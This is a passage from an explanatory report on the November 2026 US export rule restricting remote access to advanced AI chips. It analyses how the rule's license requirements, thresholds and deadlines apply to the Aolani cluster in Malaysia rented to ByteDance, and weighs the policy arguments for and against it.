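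Baker McKenzie says it is also unclear whether a company can have several ultimate parents. BIS did not settle this in its May 2026 guidance, which refers to both "an ultimate parent company" and "ultimate parent companies". Suppose that K3 and a Chinese investor each owned 40% of Aolani and had to agree on every important decision. Aolani might have no ultimate parent in China if a company can have only one, but if it can have two, the Chinese investor might be enough to trigger the license requirement. No public source links Aolani to a Chinese shareholder of that size.

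Crowell & Moring advises exporters to find out who ultimately benefits from a customer's shares. For Aolani, an exporter would also have to check where its senior managers actually run the business.

### Whether the headquarters rule affects Aivres

The headquarters rule almost certainly did not apply to Aivres's purchases in California, because BIS's May 2026 guidance describes it as covering destinations outside the United States. The place of delivery therefore matters. Nvidia's GPUs come from factories in Taiwan, and US export law covers many foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods made abroad with American technology. In 2023 BIS extended the advanced-chip version of that rule to transactions in which a company with a Chinese ultimate parent takes part, including as the purchaser.

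If Aivres bought GPU boards in Taiwan, had a contractor there build them into racks and shipped the racks straight to Malaysia, BIS could argue that the chips had gone to a Chinese-owned purchaser outside the United States, even though Aolani was the final recipient. The New York Times found that Aivres exported its equipment to Southeast Asia from the United States, so this problem probably did not arise for those shipments. Anyone reviewing the Aolani order should still check where Aivres took delivery of the chips and where the finished racks were shipped from.

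An exporter's parent company does not affect whether the exporter needs a license. But Aivres's ownership could matter if an Aivres subsidiary in Malaysia imported the racks and held them before passing them to Aolani, because the first recipient would then be a company with a Chinese parent. Aivres could avoid this by shipping directly to Aolani or using an independent importer.

### Whether BIS was "on board"

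The claim that BIS was "on board" comes from the subheading of the Tom's Hardware article, which adds "At least for now." The article offers no evidence for the claim, and the magazine probably meant that the rules did not prohibit the arrangement. The article suggests that Aolani's earlier H100 lease tested whether US regulators would object, but cites no response from them. That lease had run for about a year when the article appeared, apparently without public action from BIS. This shows at most that BIS tolerated the lease, and BIS may not have known about it.

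BIS could have granted an approval that is not public, because the law generally requires it to keep license applications confidential. The letter to Nvidia also shows that BIS sometimes gives individual companies unpublished instructions. But if Aivres did not need a license to supply Aolani, BIS would not have had to decide anything about the deal.

The May 2026 guidance is the closest BIS came to an official position before November. It told exporters to stop treating Chinese subsidiaries abroad as free to buy advanced chips, but did not tell cloud providers to stop renting those chips to Chinese customers. The Journal had reported ByteDance's plan less than three months earlier, so BIS had reason to know about such rentals. The omission is consistent with the rentals being legal, but it is not evidence that BIS had approved the ByteDance deal.

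## What the November 2026 rule changes for the cluster

In May 2026 BIS left cloud companies free to rent advanced chips to Chinese customers. The November rule ended that freedom for all but small rentals and made it harder to bring the chips into Malaysia for other customers.

The official text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), creates two license requirements that affect the cluster:

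- The data center requirement applies to advanced chips for any data center that gives a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The country requirement applies to advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there.

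Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from the country requirement as long as the exporter files reports. The reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). These companies are not exempt from the data center requirement. Oracle may therefore be able to bring Nvidia chips into Malaysia without a license, but not if it wants to use them for a large Tencent lease. Aolani, a Singapore company with a Cayman parent, probably does not qualify for the exemption.

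The rule can apply to a data center in Malaysia or Norway, because only the customer has to come from an arms-embargoed country. News summaries can mislead on this point. For example, the summary above *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes limits on data centers "in arms-embargoed nations".

### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 in a GB200 rack performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

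5,000 × 8 = 40,000 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips

| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Equivalent hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 eight-GPU servers |
| B200 in a GB200 rack | 40,000 | 300 | Just over four racks |
| B300 in a GB300 rack | 60,000 | 200 | Just under three racks |

A Chinese customer could therefore rent up to four GB200 racks in a data center without triggering the requirement. The reported cluster of 36,000 chips is 120 times the threshold. ByteDance's Norwegian lease and INF Tech's Indonesian one, with 2,304 chips each, are both almost eight times the threshold. Even the older H100 servers that ByteDance rents from Aolani could exceed it.

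Splitting a rental across several buildings does not necessarily help. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which operate as one system by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. To rent 500 racks in groups of four, ByteDance would need 125 unlinked sites, and it could not easily train one large model across them. A startup that needs only a few racks could split its rental this way much more easily.

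It is less clear how BIS will count several Chinese customers in the same building. The rule's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If BIS adds their computing power together, Aolani would need a license to rent three GB200 racks each to two unrelated Chinese firms. This makes no difference to ByteDance, which would exceed the threshold on its own.

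### What exporters and cloud companies have to do

The data center requirement depends on the exporter's "knowledge" of how someone will use the chips. In US export law, this includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by avoiding questions. After the Journal's report in March, Aivres would struggle to claim it didn't know ByteDance might use Aolani's racks. The destination alone triggers the country requirement, whatever the exporter knows.

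BIS also requires exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. The requirement covers indirect access to computing power, so ByteDance could not avoid it by renting through a reseller. Renting through a Singapore subsidiary would not help either, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China.

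A license is also needed if a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips arrive. The requirement falls on its owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that took no part in the original export. The law firm adds that chips put into a foreign-made server stay under US control, however small a part of the product they are.

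BIS will review applications under the data center requirement case by case. This is more lenient than its policy for Chinese-owned companies that want to buy chips outside China, whose applications face a presumption of denial under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register. ByteDance should therefore have a better chance of renting Blackwell chips in Malaysia than of buying them there, although BIS could still refuse.

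#### The exemption for recommendation systems

Commercial recommender systems are exempt from the data center requirement. BIS says these systems, including those used by online retailers and social media companies, do not pose the same security threat. TikTok depends on one to choose which videos to show, so the exemption could be valuable to ByteDance.

The exemption does not fit the AI development and services that the Journal reported. But the same racks can recommend videos at one time and train a chatbot at another. To rely on the exemption, Aolani would need a contract that limits how the racks are used, and a way to check the work on them without reading ByteDance's confidential data. If the cluster had mixed uses, BIS would also have to decide whether to count only the racks that do work outside the exemption.

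### When the requirements start

The official text makes the rule effective on publication, 19 November 2026. Press reports disagree about the starting date, and Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) states that the rule takes effect in 90 days. The 90 days are a separate deadline for data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold.

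| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS makes the text public |
| 19 November 2026 | Both license requirements take effect |
| About 19 December 2026 | A 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way ends |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centers that already served Chinese companies must have a license to continue |

Aolani would have to obtain a license by 17 February, not just apply for one, which could be difficult. In August the law firm Parker Poe (2026) reported that BIS had its longest licensing backlog in more than 30 years, and the firm expected more applications if the affiliates rule returned. BIS has suspended that rule only through 10 January, so those applications could start arriving five weeks before Aolani's deadline.

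### The rule applied to Aolani's racks

BIS will have to interpret a rule that it said in its announcement was written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Companies therefore have less past practice to go by than usual. BIS may also change some details after the comment period.

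| Case | Country requirement | Data center requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Racks in Malaysia already serving ByteDance | Not while they stay in place | License by 17 February 2027 to continue |
| Racks for ByteDance that Aivres has not shipped | License before shipment | License before shipment |
| Replacement GPUs for ByteDance's racks | License before shipment | License before shipment |
| New GPUs in Malaysia for other customers | License before shipment | Only if the data center, or one linked to it, also serves Chinese companies above the threshold |
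| New GPUs in the Philippines for other customers | No | Same as for the new GPUs in Malaysia |

#### Racks already running for ByteDance

If ByteDance was using the racks before 19 November, Aolani can keep serving it until the February deadline. If ByteDance starts later, Aolani needs a license first, because that would be a new use of the racks. A reviewer should therefore ask for dated bills and login records, which are better evidence of when use began than a contract signed months before the machines were ready.

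The 90 days may not cover added capacity. Suppose ByteDance had 100 racks in November and Aolani switched on another 50 for it in December. Aolani could argue that it was continuing an existing service, but BIS could treat the 50 racks as a new use of those machines. It is safer to assume BIS would treat them as new, because the deadline applies to companies that wish to "continue providing these services".

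A data center that continues to operate without a license will "face future export restrictions". This unusual penalty suggests that BIS would stop Aolani from receiving more chips, but does not clearly make it illegal to keep giving ByteDance access. The reason may be that export law normally applies when equipment crosses a border or its user or use changes, and none of these has happened to the racks.

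Applying for a license also carries a risk. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. If BIS argued that racks bought with ByteDance in mind had needed a license all along, Aolani's application could help prove a past violation.

Aolani would have a good defense. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) points out that BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed this in 2014. A company that rented out chips in 2025 could reasonably rely on that position if it had acquired them legally.

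#### Racks ordered but not shipped

Aivres needs permission on both grounds before it sends ByteDance's remaining racks to Malaysia. It can no longer rely on BIS's promise not to enforce a worldwide license requirement, because the November rule replaced that requirement with the shorter list of countries.

The 30-day allowance covers only qualifying shipments that were already on their way. A rack on an aircraft on 19 November might qualify, but a finished rack in Aivres's California warehouse would not. Racks in a Malaysian warehouse have already been exported, but they would still need a license before Aolani could use them for ByteDance, unless BIS accepted that they were part of the existing service.

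#### Spare parts and servicing

The rule's country requirement has no minimum, so even a single replacement GPU sent to Malaysia needs a license. If 2% of the cluster's chips failed each year, Aolani would have to replace 720 a year. In a GB200 rack, the GPUs sit on boards with other processors, so a repair may involve sending a whole board.

Ordinary cables, pumps and pipes should be easier to supply because they are not advanced chips. Software is harder to judge. Morrison Foerster says the data center requirement also covers software and technology associated with the chips, but an operator would need to know whether this includes routine driver updates and advice from Nvidia's engineers.

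The May 2026 allowance for "bona fide operators" is worded to cover only the effects of that month's guidance, so Aolani would be taking a risk if it relied on the allowance to service racks under a different rule.

Aolani could keep the cluster running for a time by taking parts from idle racks or from a stock of spares in Malaysia. The longer it waited for licenses, the fewer of its 36,000 chips it could rent out.

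#### Expansion for other customers

Aolani plans to install more than 10,000 of its next 22,000 GPUs in the Philippines, which is not on the list of five countries. If no Chinese company uses that site or a linked one above the threshold, the November rule does not require a license for the GPUs in the Philippines. The others, fewer than 12,000 in Malaysia, need licenses even if every customer is American.

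FriendliAI is a San Francisco company, but that probably would not make its share exempt. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American end users as well as American recipients. FriendliAI, like ByteDance, would use the machines over a network without receiving them, so Aolani would have to argue that a remote customer is an end user. It could hardly argue that for FriendliAI while denying it for ByteDance.

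ByteDance's presence could also affect machines it never uses. The data center requirement concerns chips for a building that serves Chinese companies, so a new rack for FriendliAI next to ByteDance's racks may need a license too. If Aolani linked its Malaysian and Philippine sites to share work, chips for the Philippine site could also need one. Aolani would be wise to keep ByteDance in a separate building with no technical link to the others, although this would make its capacity less flexible.

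### Who bears the risk

In March, the main danger for Aolani's backers was that ByteDance might leave. Now BIS can also force the two companies to end their contract even if both want to keep it.

| Party | What it could lose | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Aolani | ByteDance's rent, and its own access to new chips | A license, or new customers outside China |
| Aolani's lenders | Loan payments, and the easy resale of the chips | ByteDance's prepayment, or a guarantee from its parent |
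| Aivres | Sales to Malaysia and neighboring countries | Customers in the United States |
| ByteDance | Computing power, and possibly money it paid in advance | A right to a refund, and capacity elsewhere |

Aolani has the most to lose. Under the earlier assumptions, it needs about $690 million a year in rent to cover its loan, interest and electricity. If it dropped ByteDance as a customer to protect the expansion, it would have to find customers for up to 36,000 B200s and 22,000 newer GPUs at about the same time. If it kept ByteDance without a license, it could lose the right to receive the newer GPUs.

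The lenders would be in a difficult position if the rent stopped in February. If Aolani had borrowed the full $2.5 billion and paid one yearly installment, it would still owe nearly $2.1 billion, or about $58,000 per chip. The country requirement also covers transfers within Malaysia, so selling the racks to another Malaysian company could need a license. An American cloud company could buy them without a license if the seller filed the reports, but it would know it had few competing buyers. Taking over the Aolani subsidiary that owns the racks might be easier than selling them, because the same company would still own them.

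Aivres can sell undelivered racks to someone else while demand for Blackwell is strong. Its larger problem is that most of its trade with Southeast Asia probably now needs licenses. It also has the clearest legal exposure, because it exports the racks. A cautious supplier would ask Aolani for the names of its large customers and their ultimate parents before every shipment.

ByteDance can bear the financial loss more easily than the loss of computing power. Moving the work to Norway or Iceland would not avoid the data center requirement, which applies in every country. The requirement appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, since installing them there involves no export. ByteDance could try to rent capacity in an American data center, but the operator would have to expect the US government to block such rentals too.

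The contract determines whether ByteDance must keep paying after a refusal. A lender would want the rent to continue regardless, but ByteDance probably would not have accepted that without a much lower price. If the contract ends when the service becomes illegal, the parties may disagree about whether the threat of "future export restrictions" makes the service illegal.

### The Remote Access Security Act

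The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would address the gap behind that disagreement. It would bring remote access under export control law, so BIS could regulate a login to a rack in Malaysia even if nobody shipped, sold or reassigned the rack.

The November rule regulates remote access only through the hardware, by attaching conditions to the export of a chip and to later changes in its use. As the law firm's analysis in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains, this narrows but does not fully reverse the position BIS took in 2009. The bill could therefore matter more than the rule for a cluster that was already complete and rented to ByteDance.

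Congress could also make the policy last longer. BIS can amend or suspend its own rules quickly, as it did when it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it. The bill would give BIS firmer authority, but BIS would still have to decide which remote uses need a license.

The lopsided House vote shows that limits on remote access had broad support well before the November scandal over Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. The scandal may explain the rule's timing, but BIS had been asking how to handle remote-access rentals since 2023.

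As of early December the act is still a bill, but lenders making a five-year loan to Aolani should allow for the possibility that it becomes law.

### How governments have responded

Malaysian ministers have mostly promised to cooperate with the rule. They have good reason to, because BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status under US export controls. BIS may also add foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List.

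Malaysia may find the rule hard to enforce because its own 2025 permit rule does not cover remote use. It could help by checking that the racks are where Aolani says they are, but it would probably need another law or a condition in the data center's approval to stop ByteDance from logging in.

Singapore, where Aolani is headquartered, is one of the five listed countries, so its companies now face licensing requirements for chips they install at home or next door. Singapore's public action against Megaspeed did not concern renting chips to Chinese customers. Singapore could forbid such rentals only by adopting its own policy.

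China can retaliate by letting its suspended export controls on 16 American entities return around 10 January, when BIS's suspension of the affiliates rule also expires. Trade talks before then could affect ByteDance's chances of getting a license, even though BIS is supposed to judge each application on its own facts.

### Should Chinese companies be able to rent the chips?

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale" to its foremost enemy. Nvidia had defended overseas clouds as a source of American revenue and jobs. The evidence supports some of the claims behind these positions much better than others.

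#### Renting provides what the export ban withholds

Possessing the chip adds little for a company building an AI model, because a B200 rented abroad does the same calculations as one in Beijing and the customer can take home the model it has trained. Reports of Chinese companies training models in Southeast Asian data centers support this.

Renting gives the United States more control afterwards than smuggling does. BIS can threaten Aolani's supply and give ByteDance 90 days, but it has no comparable power over a smuggled rack in China. That control helps only if the government knows about the rental and the cloud company can afford to obey.

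The ban also does not withhold all of this computing power from ByteDance. The cluster equals about 90,000 H100s, and the H200 is about as fast as the H100 in raw calculations. ByteDance could in principle have legally bought the same raw speed in H200s, which both governments were willing to approve. But disagreements over conditions delayed the purchases, and the H200 is less suited to the largest models, so the Malaysian cluster would still have given ByteDance a real advantage.

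#### The computing power could threaten US security

BIS says advanced models could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. This is plausible for AI in general, and a capable commercial model can have military uses that its developer did not intend.

There is little evidence about this cluster. Its reported purposes are commercial, and ByteDance was not on the Entity List in March. The data center requirement applies because of where a customer is based, regardless of what it has done. Supporters can argue that the United States can't inspect every model ByteDance trains and might discover a military use too late. But Washington was willing to let ByteDance buy H200s if it checked its customers for military links. A similar condition in a rental license would address the same risk less drastically, especially since Aolani could suspend the service.

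#### Rentals bring money and jobs to the United States

An order worth more than $2.5 billion benefits Nvidia and its American suppliers. But the United States gains less than the full price, because part of the money would go to Aivres, which appears to have a Chinese parent, and ByteDance's rent would go to a Singapore company.

The United States loses the sale only if nobody else wants the chips. While Blackwell racks are scarce, Nvidia can offer ByteDance's share to another buyer, perhaps an American one. Nvidia's argument would be stronger if supply caught up with demand, or if licensing delays drove away Southeast Asian customers with no ties to China.

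#### Rentals keep the chips outside China

This is plausible while ByteDance can log in to the racks from its own offices. The data center requirement would take that access away, which could increase smuggling unless inspections also improve.

The allegations in the Super Micro case suggest that selling to companies in Southeast Asia has not reliably kept chips out of China. They are a reason to check who receives the chips, which the country requirement lets BIS do before each shipment, but not by themselves a reason to ban a genuine rental from a company that can show where its racks are.

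#### Chinese companies will buy from rivals instead

ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are reportedly shifting their 2027 budgets toward Chinese alternatives, which is some evidence for this. The shift would give Chinese chipmakers money and demanding customers, and both could help them improve.

The rule is unlikely to be the only cause, because Chinese regulators had been discouraging purchases from Nvidia since August 2025. Planned spending also doesn't show how much computing power the companies will get. If the Chinese chips are slower or hard to obtain, the companies could spend the same amount and still train fewer models, which is what supporters of the rule want.

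It is too early to tell which effect is larger. Chinese companies can lawfully keep using much of their existing rented capacity until at least 17 February, so if their work slows before then, the more likely cause is cloud companies acting early or Nvidia's suspended shipments. A better test will be whether, and how quickly, Chinese companies can replace any Blackwell clusters they lose after that date.
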